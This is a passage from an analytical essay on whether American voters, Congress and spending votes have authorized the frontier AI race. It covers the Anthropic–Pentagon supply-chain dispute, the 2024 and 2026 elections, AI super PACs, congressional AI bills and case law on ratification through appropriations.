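The judges disagreed about how far to trust the executive. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the designation before her was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), she wrote of the government's justification that "the record is slim". According to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*, the appeals judges had weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases during a war. The majority ruled in September that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk.

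At a hearing in May, Neomi Rao, one of the majority judges, had called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). The same concern applies to the models the Pentagon had also agreed to buy from Anthropic's competitors.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thought the court would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

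Whichever side wins, the courts will have decided what the government may legally do. The law at issue in Washington is a procurement security act that Congress passed in 2018, years before Claude existed. The act may let Hegseth exclude a supplier, but Congress did not decide, when it passed the act, whether companies should build frontier AI or what the military should use it for.

The dispute is evidence against treating a government contract as public authorization. If buying Claude in 2025 showed that the public had authorized Anthropic's work, blacklisting Claude in 2026 should show that the public had withdrawn its permission, but neither the government nor the company acted as if it had. Officials did not order Anthropic to stop training models. On September 29, four days after losing in the appeals court, Anthropic joined five other companies in signing Trump's Accord at the White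 House. The two sides disagreed about the terms on which the military could use a model, and both assumed that Anthropic would keep building more powerful ones.

The episode is weak evidence that elected officials control whether companies develop the technology. They showed that they could hurt a supplier, and they went further than winding down the relationship, as Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review* observed. But they used their power to demand fewer restrictions on a finished model, which shows control over a purchase.

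### Approval as a signal

Government support may matter as a signal even when the government pays for nothing and decides little. When a president appears beside AI executives, investors may conclude that strict regulation is unlikely, rival governments that America intends to race, and citizens that someone responsible has reviewed and approved the project. Son told Trump at the Stargate launch that the companies "wouldn't have decided unless you won", which, if true, means that Trump's election and support affected what they built.

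Son's claim may not be entirely true, since he had good reason to flatter a new president. Ellison told Trump that the project would be impossible without him, then mentioned that the first data centers were already under construction. According to Epoch AI, land clearing in Abilene began in May 2024, when Biden was president.

The financing of the Ohio campus suggests another limit of White House support, which might reassure investors about politics but could not assure them that OpenAI would pay the rent. Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts of data center capacity and has reportedly agreed to pay up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site at a loss (Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*).

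Trump's appearance at the launch could send an effective signal without being a decision, since the companies could still have finished the buildings in Abilene if he had stayed away. Refusals by other officials would have had direct consequences. The companies would have lost the Ohio land if the Energy Department had refused the lease, and the Shackelford campus would have been short of power if Texas had refused the gas permit. But those officials were deciding about a site and a power plant. AGI came up at the White House, where nobody was asking Trump for permission to build it.

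The government can also easily reverse its signals of support. The US military under Trump used Claude throughout 2025, but in February 2026, with no public vote on Anthropic in between, Trump was calling the company a "radical left, woke company".

### Who answers for these projects

A defender of the government can fairly reply that elected officials have openly backed these projects and voters can hold them to account. Trump announced Stargate himself, signed the Genesis order and publicly told agencies to drop Anthropic. Voters who dislike any of this know whom to blame, which they often don't when a company's board decides in private. In Pitkin's terms this is accountability, and it has already had some effect. After candidates who favor restrictions on data centers won races in November 2026, OpenAI discussed revising its expectations for computing capacity in 2027, according to Radar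 Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026).

But voters can hold officials accountable only after the fact, and for these projects that may be late. The Constitution bars Trump from winning a third term, so voters can punish only his party or his chosen successor. OpenAI expects the Ohio campus to have its first capacity in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032, and its lease runs for 20 years. A president who won in 2028 on a promise to stop the campus would inherit an unfinished site, a federal lease and private contracts.

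Voters can also hold officials responsible only for what those officials did. They can punish Trump's party for leasing the land and praising the companies, but they cannot vote out Altman or Son. A state that elects a governor opposed to data centers may keep them out, but OpenAI can then look for another site. Epoch AI reported that by April 2026 OpenAI had, for its own reasons, dropped an expansion of the Abilene campus and decided to put that capacity elsewhere.

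## Did voters choose the AI race at an election?

Voters could authorize the AI race most directly by electing a candidate who promised it. There is a fairly good argument that Americans did so in 2024. That July, the Republican Party adopted a platform with a plank on AI. Its candidate, Donald Trump, then won the popular vote and all seven swing states, and Republicans took the Senate and held the House (Mesa 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). On his first day in office, Trump carried out the plank's main promise.

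Voters also had some notice of Trump's wider views. On Logan Paul's podcast in June 2024, he said the United States had to stay ahead of China in AI, though he also found the technology alarming. Anyone who preferred President Biden's approach could vote for Kamala Harris, his vice president. Trump's party won after publishing its promise and then kept it, which is roughly how an electoral mandate is supposed to work.

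### Two sentences in a platform

The Republican platform's AI plank is two sentences long. Republicans promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, which they accused of hindering innovation, and to support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" in its place. They put this under a general promise to lead the world in emerging industries, next to planks on cryptocurrency and space. None of the platform's 20 headline promises is about AI.

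The Republican plank is decent evidence of a mandate to repeal Biden's order. It is much weaker evidence of a mandate for what followed, since Republicans did not mention AGI, superintelligence, federal land for data centers or lawsuits against state AI laws in it. Voters could have learned very little from it about what companies would build once the order was gone. Trump made "global AI dominance" official policy only after the election, in Order 14179.

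Voters also could not easily have chosen against the race in 2024. In her speech accepting the Democratic nomination, Harris promised that America would lead the world in AI and would win the competition for the century, not China. The candidates disagreed about safety rules, but neither proposed to stop or pause frontier development. On that question, the election did not meet the part of the five-part yardstick that requires a real alternative.

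### Why political scientists doubt mandates

Even if the plank had been ten pages long and had promised superintelligence by name, many political scientists would doubt that Trump's victory showed public approval of it. The classic statement of this doubt is Robert Dahl's *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990). It begins with election night in 1980, when Ronald Reagan won just under 51 percent of the vote and the incoming vice president, George H. W. Bush, announced that voters had given Reagan a mandate for peace, prosperity and opportunity, among other things.

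Dahl distinguished two claims that presidents tend to conflate. The first, that winning gives a president the constitutional authority to pursue his policies, is true. The second is that a majority of voters prefer those policies. Vote totals can't establish this because a ballot records which candidate a voter chose but not why. Before systematic surveys of voters began around 1940, presidents who claimed a mandate were guessing. Dahl also denied that a president has any special standing to interpret an election, since members of Congress won elections too.

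A puzzle named after Moisei Ostrogorski, an early scholar of political parties, shows how wrong such a guess can be. In a hypothetical election, two parties, X and Y, disagree about taxes, immigration and AI, and there are five groups of voters, each with 20 percent of the electorate. Each voter cares equally about the three issues and votes for the party they agree with on most of them.

| Group | Taxes | Immigration | AI | Votes for |
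|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | Y | Y | Y |
| 2 | Y | X | Y | Y |
| 3 | Y | Y | X | Y |
| 4 | X | X | X | X |
| 5 | X | X | X | X |
| **Support for X** | **60%** | **60%** | **60%** | **40%** |

In a hypothetical election, Party Y beats Party X by 60 to 40. Yet 60 percent of voters prefer X's policy on each of three issues: taxes, immigration and AI. If Y's leader claimed a mandate for Y's AI policy, the claim would conflict with what three in five voters prefer.

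The example shows only that this can happen. It depends on Y's supporters being lukewarm and X's agreeing with their party about everything, and it doesn't imply that Trump's voters opposed his AI policy. But real elections involve dozens of issues, and voters care far more about some than others, so a winner can easily hold an unpopular position on an issue that few people were thinking about.

### Promises kept and mandates perceived

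Research on party promises gives a partial answer to Dahl. Thomson, Royed and colleagues (2017), in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges*, checked more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries and found that parties governing alone were the most likely to keep theirs. A voter who reads a platform can therefore learn something about what the party will do. That helps the argument from the 2024 plank, because it means voters had usable information, but it doesn't show that they wanted what the party promised. In the example above, Y would go against the majority three times if it kept all its promises.

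*Mandate Politics* (2006), by Grossback, Peterson and Stimson, treats a mandate as something politicians perceive. After the elections of 1964, 1980 and 1994, journalists and politicians largely agreed that voters had sent a message, and members of Congress departed from their usual voting patterns for some months to follow it. A perceived mandate has these effects whether or not the perception is accurate.

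By this test, the 2024 election does not look like a mandate for the AI race. Eight months later, a Senate with a new Republican majority refused to block state AI laws. That is hard to explain if senators believed voters had told them to remove obstacles for the AI industry.

### How much voters thought about AI in 2024

AI barely featured in surveys of what voters cared about, which is perhaps the simplest problem with the mandate argument. In September 2024 Gallup asked registered voters about 22 issues, from the economy to transgender rights, and AI was not on the list. The Pew Research Center asked about ten issues and also left it out. In the exit poll for the major television networks, voters chose their top issue from five: democracy, the economy, abortion, immigration and foreign policy.

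This evidence is indirect, because polls that don't ask about AI can't show whether people care about it, and some voters surely did. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) asserts that nobody would have named data centers as their top issue in 2024, which is a plausible guess but not a survey result. Still, pollsters want to include the issues that affect votes, and several experienced teams independently thought AI wasn't one of them.

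### The midterms of November 2026

Two years later, pollsters were asking about AI, and Trump's party lost badly. Democrats won about 56 percent of the national House vote and at least 260 of the 435 seats, with two Louisiana runoffs still to come. In the Senate they gained nine seats, giving them 54 to the Republicans' 44, and the two independents also side with the Democrats. The new Congress, which meets in January 2027, will have several AI bills to consider.

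Some people read the midterm result as a verdict on AI. The Conversation's *Backlash against data centers helped Democrats win the midterms* (2026) called it "a stunning rebuke" to the industry. Slade, Stockton and colleagues thought voters had clearly told politicians to regulate data centers or lose (*The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson*, 2026).

Poll results on whether AI influenced votes depend heavily on how pollsters asked the question. The figures below come from Lundry's *Data Center Doldrums* (2026), EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), and Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026).

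| Survey in fall 2026 | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress | 56% |
| AP-NORC | AI was among the most important issues in their vote | 35% |
| Gallup | Data center construction was extremely important to their vote | 30% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centers were crucial | About 25% |
| TrueDot, paid for by OpenAI | Data centers were the single most important issue | 3% |
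| Cygnal, a Republican firm | AI drove their vote | 1% |

These figures can all be right, because many voters will agree that something was a factor but few will put it first. Lundry describes an experiment in the TrueDot survey. The pollsters split their sample at random and asked half of it how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. OpenAI had an interest in a low number, but the 24-point gap comes from the wording and is a reason for caution about the 56 percent in NBC's exit poll.

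Even in the NBC poll, AI ranked well behind other concerns. Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90 percent of voters, the cost of living for 89 percent and the war in Iran for 74 percent. *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results* (Garofalo, 2026) is clearly sympathetic to the data center explanation, but concedes that high prices, the war and the usual midterm swing against the president's party pointed to a Democratic win anyway.

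### The measures that named data centers

The clearest votes were local. In Wilmington, Ohio, the city council had rezoned about 546 acres for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to put all four rezonings on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but voters still overturned the rezonings, by about 80 percent, according to Lundry. These were four of the 47 local measures on data centers, and voters opposed the data centers in nearly all of them.

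By the standard used here, Wilmington's vote is much better evidence of a public decision than either national election. Voters had the power to decide about particular pieces of land, and a no vote had consequences, but they were not voting on the AI race. When TrueDot asked what worried voters about data centers, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills and 15 percent chose harms from AI. The restrictive side also did best when the question was concrete, averaging 81 percent in advisory votes on whether residents wanted data centers at all and 51 percent in votes on procedural rules that didn't mention them.

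Only about 260,000 people voted on these measures, compared with some 119 million who voted for the House. Most of the places that held them also had somebody who already objected to a data center, so the results show local opinion in places like Wilmington, not national opinion.

### The industry's money on both sides

AI companies and investors also tried to influence the 2026 elections, mainly through super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Two networks with different goals led the spending.

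Leading the Future favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. According to Stan, its other large donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna. Anthropic is a major backer of Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Each network has one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats.

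The biggest fight between Leading the Future and Public First was over Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety bill, the RAISE Act, and was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters who wanted safety rules could have chosen either man, so the result doesn't show that voters preferred light regulation.

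In the general election, Leading the Future's largest effort in a competitive race was in South Carolina, where groups linked to it spent an estimated $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted twelve competitive races with a declared winner in which AI or cryptocurrency groups had spent money, and the side that received most of their support lost nine. But much of this money came from cryptocurrency groups, including $64 million spent on a failed effort to defeat Sherrod Brown in Ohio.

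Most Republicans in close races lost regardless of who paid for their advertisements, so these losses are weak evidence of what voters thought about AI. The industry's victories are even weaker evidence that voters endorsed the donors' views, because super PACs gave much of their general election support to candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it.

### Reading 2026 with the same caution

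Anyone who doubts that voters authorized the AI race in 2024 should also doubt that they forbade it in 2026, because Dahl's objection applies to both elections. The midterms also provide a real case of the mismatch in the Ostrogorski example. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republican voters opposed having a data center built in their community but voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. According to Lundry, 62 percent were opposed. If those candidates had won, nobody could have fairly counted these votes as support for data centers.

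The parties' positions had also moved closer together. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, had grown more skeptical of data centers before he lost, and Reason points out that Democrats who emphasized data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. Reason's explanation is that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers, so attacking them no longer set a Democrat apart. If so, voters' choice between the parties is weak evidence of what they think about data centers, and even weaker evidence of what they think about superintelligence. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, was wary of treating some of the opposition as a national mandate, because parts of the country want the investment (Mills).

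Both elections provide limited evidence, but not equally so. By 2026 voters had heard a good deal about AI, a majority told exit pollsters it was at least a major factor, and some candidates had made specific promises. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all ran on platforms with hard-line positions on data centers. The 2026 evidence is at least as strong as that from 2024, when the winning side had two sentences on AI and pollsters hardly asked about it.

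Defenders of the 2024 mandate can point out that Trump wasn't on the ballot in 2026 and that the midterms did not change his legal authority as president. But if winning an election shows public approval of a policy in the winner's platform, then voters in three large states have since approved restrictions on the data centers the race depends on. If it doesn't, Trump's victory did not show public approval of the race.

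## What has Congress voted on, and what has it not?

Elections are a poor way to find out whether the public approves of the AI race, but members of Congress could have approved it on the public's behalf. They vote on particular texts, usually under their own names, so their votes can be far more specific than a vote for president. Since 2020 they have voted to coordinate AI research, subsidize chip factories and speed up the military's use of AI. As far as the public record shows, neither chamber has voted on whether companies should build AGI or superintelligence.

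### What passed, and by how much

These are the main votes on AI policy since 2020.

| Date | Measure | House | Senate | What it did about AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | National AI Initiative Act, inside the fiscal 2021 defense act | 335–78 | 84–13 | Set up a program to coordinate federal AI research |
| July 2022 | CHIPS and Science Act | 243–187 | 64–33 | Subsidized chip factories and authorized research |
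| February and April 2025 | Take It Down Act | 409–2 | Passed without a tally | Banned publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes |
| May 22, 2025 | House budget bill | 215–214 | None on this version | Would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years |
| July 1, 2025 | Amendment to the Senate's budget bill | None | 99–1 | Removed the moratorium on state AI laws |
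| December 2025 | Fiscal 2026 defense act | 312–112 | 77–20 | Told the Pentagon to adopt AI, secure it and plan for AGI |
| July 22, 2026 | Fiscal 2027 defense bill | 216–212 | Not passed by mid-October | Not yet law |

The National AI Initiative Act is the nearest thing to a founding statute for American AI policy. Its first listed purpose is to ensure continued US leadership in AI research and development. It also directed the government's standards agency to write a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. Trump vetoed the defense act that contained it, for reasons unrelated to AI. Both chambers overrode the veto by more than the required two-thirds, but members were voting on the whole defense act, which ran to well over a thousand pages. The law also defines AI broadly enough to include a spam filter.

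The chip law of 2022 was a $280 billion package for semiconductors and research. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) lists it among several large bipartisan laws passed after a crisis. The law helped AI companies, which need advanced chips, but carmakers and weapons manufacturers need chips too, and a shortage of ordinary chips was one of the main arguments for the bill. OpenAI released ChatGPT four months after the vote. Members who supported either law could reasonably say they wanted America to lead in AI, but they were not voting on the race as it looks now.

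Congress has restricted AI as well as promoted it, though only narrowly. Members of both parties supported the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate deepfakes of people without their consent, once the harm was plain and the victims were easy to identify.

### The 99–1 vote

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill by a single vote. The bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for the bill, said afterwards that she hadn't known the moratorium was there and would have voted no if she had. Because the margin was one vote, hers could have changed the result.

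The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. On July 1, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted against it.

This is the clearest recorded vote on AI policy that either chamber has held. The amendment concerned one provision, every senator voted, and the result went against what much of the industry wanted. But senators agreed less than the margin suggests. Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise with Blackburn failed, and he has kept working for a national framework. The vote was also about which level of government may regulate AI. A senator could want companies to build superintelligence as fast as possible and still think that Tennessee should be free to protect its musicians from voice cloning.

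Supporters of preemption tried again that fall to add it to the defense act and failed, so Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025.

### A committee to plan for AGI

Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, and members now use it for AI policy because it is one of the few bills they treat as essential. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, counted nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 act. Many speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI, while others require standards for using it. For example, the Pentagon must write security standards for the AI it adopts and put them into procurement contracts, and the National Security Agency must issue guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft and sabotage by foreign governments, according to Lawfare.

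Section 1535 is the most relevant here because it partly concerns AGI. It requires the defense secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior officials. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the Pentagon had until April 1, 2026, to create the committee, which must meet every quarter and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

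The committee's work is study and planning. Its members must forecast where AI models are heading, assess rival countries' progress, and write policies for adopting advanced systems and managing their risks. DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* (2025) described it as a panel on the military implications of AGI and other advanced AI.

This isn't quite neutral, since officials who write an adoption policy assume there may be something worth adopting. An earlier Senate bill, S. 2604, favored adoption more strongly. According to Congress Docket, it called for a Pentagon strategy for adopting AGI, with measurable goals and possible funding through purchase commitments, loans or loan guarantees. But it did not direct anyone to build AGI.

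In the river town, the council might ask its harbor master to report on how a bridge would affect shipping and how the town's boats could use it. The request would show that the council thinks a bridge is possible, perhaps even likely, but the builder couldn't reasonably treat it as a construction permit.

Section 1535 shows that Congress knew about AGI by December 2025, but not how many members noticed the section. Ripon Advance's *Several Nunn-backed provisions secured in final NDAA* (2025) lists what one congressman, Zach Nunn of Iowa, won in the same act, including survivor benefits for the families of firefighters who die of cancer and a defense technology partnership with Taiwan. A member could have voted for the act because of any of these.

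### The unfinished defense bill for 2027

The next defense act is stuck for reasons unrelated to AI. The Senate Armed Services Committee sent its version to the full Senate in June 2026. Democrats blocked it in July, and the House passed its own version on July 22 by four votes. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats in both chambers objected to the war in Iran. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said that supporting anything on defense would mean "de facto supporting this war". House Republicans had also arranged to attach a voter identification bill to the measure before sending it to the Senate.

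Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the House had passed the bill, but in the Senate only the committee had approved it. By early December, there was no public sign that it had become law.

The 216 votes for the House bill are weak evidence of support for military AI, because the 212 votes against it were not votes against military AI. The larger majorities for earlier defense acts are also weak evidence of such support.

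### The bills that have not had a vote

In September 2026, several current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly that the companies' products could threaten humanity's existence. Members of Congress responded with a burst of activity, much of it on bills they had already written. None of the bills below is known to have had a recorded floor vote in either chamber.

| Bill | What it would decide | Last reported position |
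|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill (S. 2938) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI and assess risks, including loss of control | The sponsors asked for a vote in September 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte–Trahan) | Large developers would publish safety frameworks, and federal law would displace state laws on AI development for three years | No floor action before the midterms |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Advanced models sold in the US would need a shutdown switch, which the companies would control | One senator blocked it on September 16 |
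| Lieu–Moran bill | Powerful models would need a kill switch, and the Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns | No floor action before the midterms |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Superintelligence would be illegal, and advanced development would pause until a new department wrote safety rules | Published on September 23 |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill in June that seems to be what others have called the Great American AI Act. By September they were promoting their bill as the FRONTIER Act. It would require developers to publish information on whether a model could pose a "catastrophic risk", and Trahan said it would put responsibility for AI safety in the Commerce Department, where the public could see it. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) explains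 that some safety advocates and Democrats dislike the bill's three-year block on state laws. Trahan herself said the bill should be only a start.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to congressional leaders asking for a vote on their testing program because "industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley said he was glad the administration was already doing some informal testing and wanted to put "a little more process around it."

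The Sanders–Casar bill goes much further than the others. Companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before developing a system, and get its final approval before releasing one to the public. The bill would also ban systems that show certain early signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive people, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Depending on how the department interpreted those signs, the ban could cover systems well short of superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar said that the pause would not apply to all AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports regulation, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but preferred a "more measured approach", Roll Call reported.

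Of these five bills, only Sanders and Casar's would determine whether superintelligence may exist. The other four presuppose that companies will keep building more powerful models and set conditions for how they do it, so Congress could pass all four without deciding whether companies should build such models.

### One objection in the Senate

The bill from Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to passing. On September 16 he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without individual votes unless a senator objects. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Kennedy thought his idea was the only one with a chance in the near term, and that he didn't know whether anyone would object.

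Rand Paul of Kentucky objected to the bill. According to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), he thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI and possible safeguards. Kennedy rejected the proposal because he thought another study would only cause delay.

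Paul was the only senator who had to take a side against the kill switch, though headlines said the Senate had blocked it. He wanted Congress to investigate the risks of superintelligence and wasn't defending the technology. Two weeks later, Cruz also used an objection to stop Mark Warner's bill for an AI safety board. These two objections don't show how the other senators would have voted.

Other members were negotiating in private. The Senate majority leader, John Thune, was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on a bill they had not yet released. Cruz, whose committee would have had to consider the bill, said at the end of September that there was no bipartisan agreement and that any committee work would have to wait until after the election. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that this frustrated him. In the House, some Democrats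 asked Speaker Johnson to delay the fall recess until members had passed AI safeguards (CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*), but Johnson had already signaled that the House would not act before the recess.

The members who expected nothing to happen gave several reasons. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed other unfinished work in Congress, including a budget, and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?" Warner said Congress never acts until it has a "holy heck moment", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Congress has three AI bills and no timetable for a vote*. Neither man was arguing for superintelligence.

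The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Sponsors who are still in office can reintroduce their bills, but the legislative process starts over.

### Has Congress approved the race?

There is a respectable case that Congress has endorsed the AI race. Over six years, under two presidents and with each party in the majority at some point, it has passed laws to support American leadership in AI, some by very large majorities. It has passed none of the bills to test, pause or ban the most advanced systems. By the fall of 2026, members could not claim to be unaware of the concerns, because the heads of leading AI companies were themselves calling for a slowdown. Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wished, but that "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its lead over China.

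The first half of this case is correct. Congress has approved federal AI research, domestic chip production and military use of AI, so these policies don't rest on the president's support alone. A company that builds an AI tool for the Pentagon can cite statutes that encourage the Pentagon to buy such tools.

The second half equates failing to pass a restriction with deciding to permit what it would have restricted. When a chamber votes a bill down by roll call, there is a record of how each member voted. For the five bills above, there is only one senator's objection and some statements to reporters. Johnson's remarks are good evidence of his own views, but he is one of 435 representatives.

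Counting inaction as approval also has awkward implications. Congress has repeatedly failed to override state AI laws. If its failure to ban superintelligence counts as permission, then its failure to override the states should count as approval of their AI laws, including those Trump has told his attorney general to challenge. Few people who draw the first conclusion would accept the second. Courts have their own rules for deciding when congressional silence counts as approval, and these matter most when Congress has continued to fund a policy.

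This record does not show that Congress opposes the AI race. The 99–1 vote is the only result that looks like a rebuke to the industry, and it left companies free to build whatever they liked, subject to state law. Some members who have said nothing about superintelligence may well be content for companies to pursue it, and others may never have thought about it.

A floor vote on the Sanders–Casar bill would be much better evidence, whichever way it went. If the House rejected the ban by 350 to 80, for example, people who think Congress has authorized frontier development could cite a recorded choice between alternatives, which no existing law provides. They would still have to interpret it carefully, because a member could vote no over the new department, or the pause on systems short of superintelligence, and still want superintelligence banned.

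## Can spending votes ratify a policy that was never put to a vote?

Congress has not voted on superintelligence, but it votes on spending every year, and some of that money goes to AI. A defender of the AI race can therefore argue that legislators who keep paying for a policy have approved it, even if they never debated it. American courts have heard versions of this argument for more than a century, usually when an official acted without clear legal power and the government argued that Congress had later funded the action. In some cases judges accepted the argument and treated the funding as ratification, while in others they rejected it. Their reasons help show what a vote to fund AI can prove.

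### How Congress spends money

The Constitution forbids any payment from the Treasury without an appropriation, a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. The president proposes a budget, and the House and Senate appropriations committees each divide the work among twelve subcommittees, which write one bill apiece. Both chambers have to pass the same text before the president can sign it. The bills are often late. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its last five bills for fiscal 2027 on November 16, more than six weeks after the fiscal year had begun. When Congress hasn't passed the bills by the start of the fiscal year, it usually passes a continuing resolution, which keeps agencies running at roughly their previous level of funding.

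Members seldom vote on a single line of a spending bill. The committee's draft defense bill, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense* (2026), has one figure, $56,052,343,000, for the pay, clothing and travel of the active-duty Army. A senator who wants to change one item can propose an amendment if the chamber's leaders allow it. Otherwise the senator must vote for or against the whole bill, and if it fails, part of the government could shut down.

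Congress can be more precise. The same draft provides about $11.5 billion for Army National Guard personnel and reserves $42,156,000 of it for the State Partnership Program, which pairs state Guard units with foreign militaries. This instruction is in the bill itself, so the Pentagon would have to follow it if the bill became law.

Many other instructions appear only in the explanatory statement that the committee publishes alongside each bill. In it, members say how they expect agencies to divide the money, and they argue with the administration. In the *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, for example, they complain that officials requested $43 billion for munitions contracts as one-time money. Agencies usually follow these statements because the same committee will write their next budget, but the statements are not law. The Supreme Court confirmed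 this in *Lincoln v. Vigil* (1993), when it let the Indian Health Service close a program for disabled children that Congress had known about but had never written into a spending law. An enthusiastic paragraph about AI in a committee statement is good evidence of what the committee thinks, but most other members of Congress may never have read it.

Congress also separates paying for a program from authorizing it. An authorization act sets up the program, and an appropriation supplies the money. *Hinds' Precedents, Volume 4*, part of an old collection of House rulings, includes the heading "Mere appropriation not law of authorization". This is a House procedural rule that members often waive, but it counts against the view that funding a program automatically authorizes it.

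### When money counted as approval

The best-known example of ratification through spending is the Supreme Court's *Swayne & Hoyt v. United States* (1937). Steamship companies carrying freight through the Panama Canal charged $2 a ton more to customers who would not promise to use only their ships. The secretary of commerce canceled these rates, and the companies argued that he had no power to do so. Congress had given that power to a Shipping Board, and President Franklin Roosevelt had moved it to the Commerce Department by an executive order that the companies considered invalid.

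The Court didn't need to decide whether Roosevelt's order was valid. The justices reasoned that Congress could have moved the power itself, so it could also approve the move afterwards, and that it had done so. Members had voted on texts that named the order. In spending acts from 1934 to 1936, Congress mentioned it and gave the department money to carry out the shipping law. In another act in 1936, Congress described the Board's functions as "now vested in the Department of Commerce" under the order.

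The U.S. Supreme Court has sometimes required less. In *Brooks v. Dewar* (1941), ranchers challenged the fees that the interior secretary charged for grazing on public land. Congress had repeatedly spent part of the fee money on improving the land, knowing how the secretary was raising it, and the Court held that this spending ratified his action. *Fleming v. Mohawk Wrecking & Lumber Co.* (1947) concerned President Truman's decision to merge the wartime price-control agency into a new office. The Court found that a statute already gave Truman the power, then added that Congress had confirmed the merger by funding the office.

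All three disputes were about which office should use a power or how it should collect a fee. Congress had already decided that the government would regulate shipping, charge for grazing and control prices.

### When it did not

In 1942 the Army removed Mitsuye Endo, an American citizen of Japanese ancestry, from Sacramento. The government conceded that she was loyal but kept her in a camp under the rules of a civilian agency, the War Relocation Authority, which required even loyal citizens to get its permission before leaving. Government lawyers argued that Congress had ratified this detention by funding the agency in 1943 and 1944. Congress could have learned about the rules before then, since officials had described them in reports and at hearings, and they had come up on the House floor before a vote on the agency's funding.

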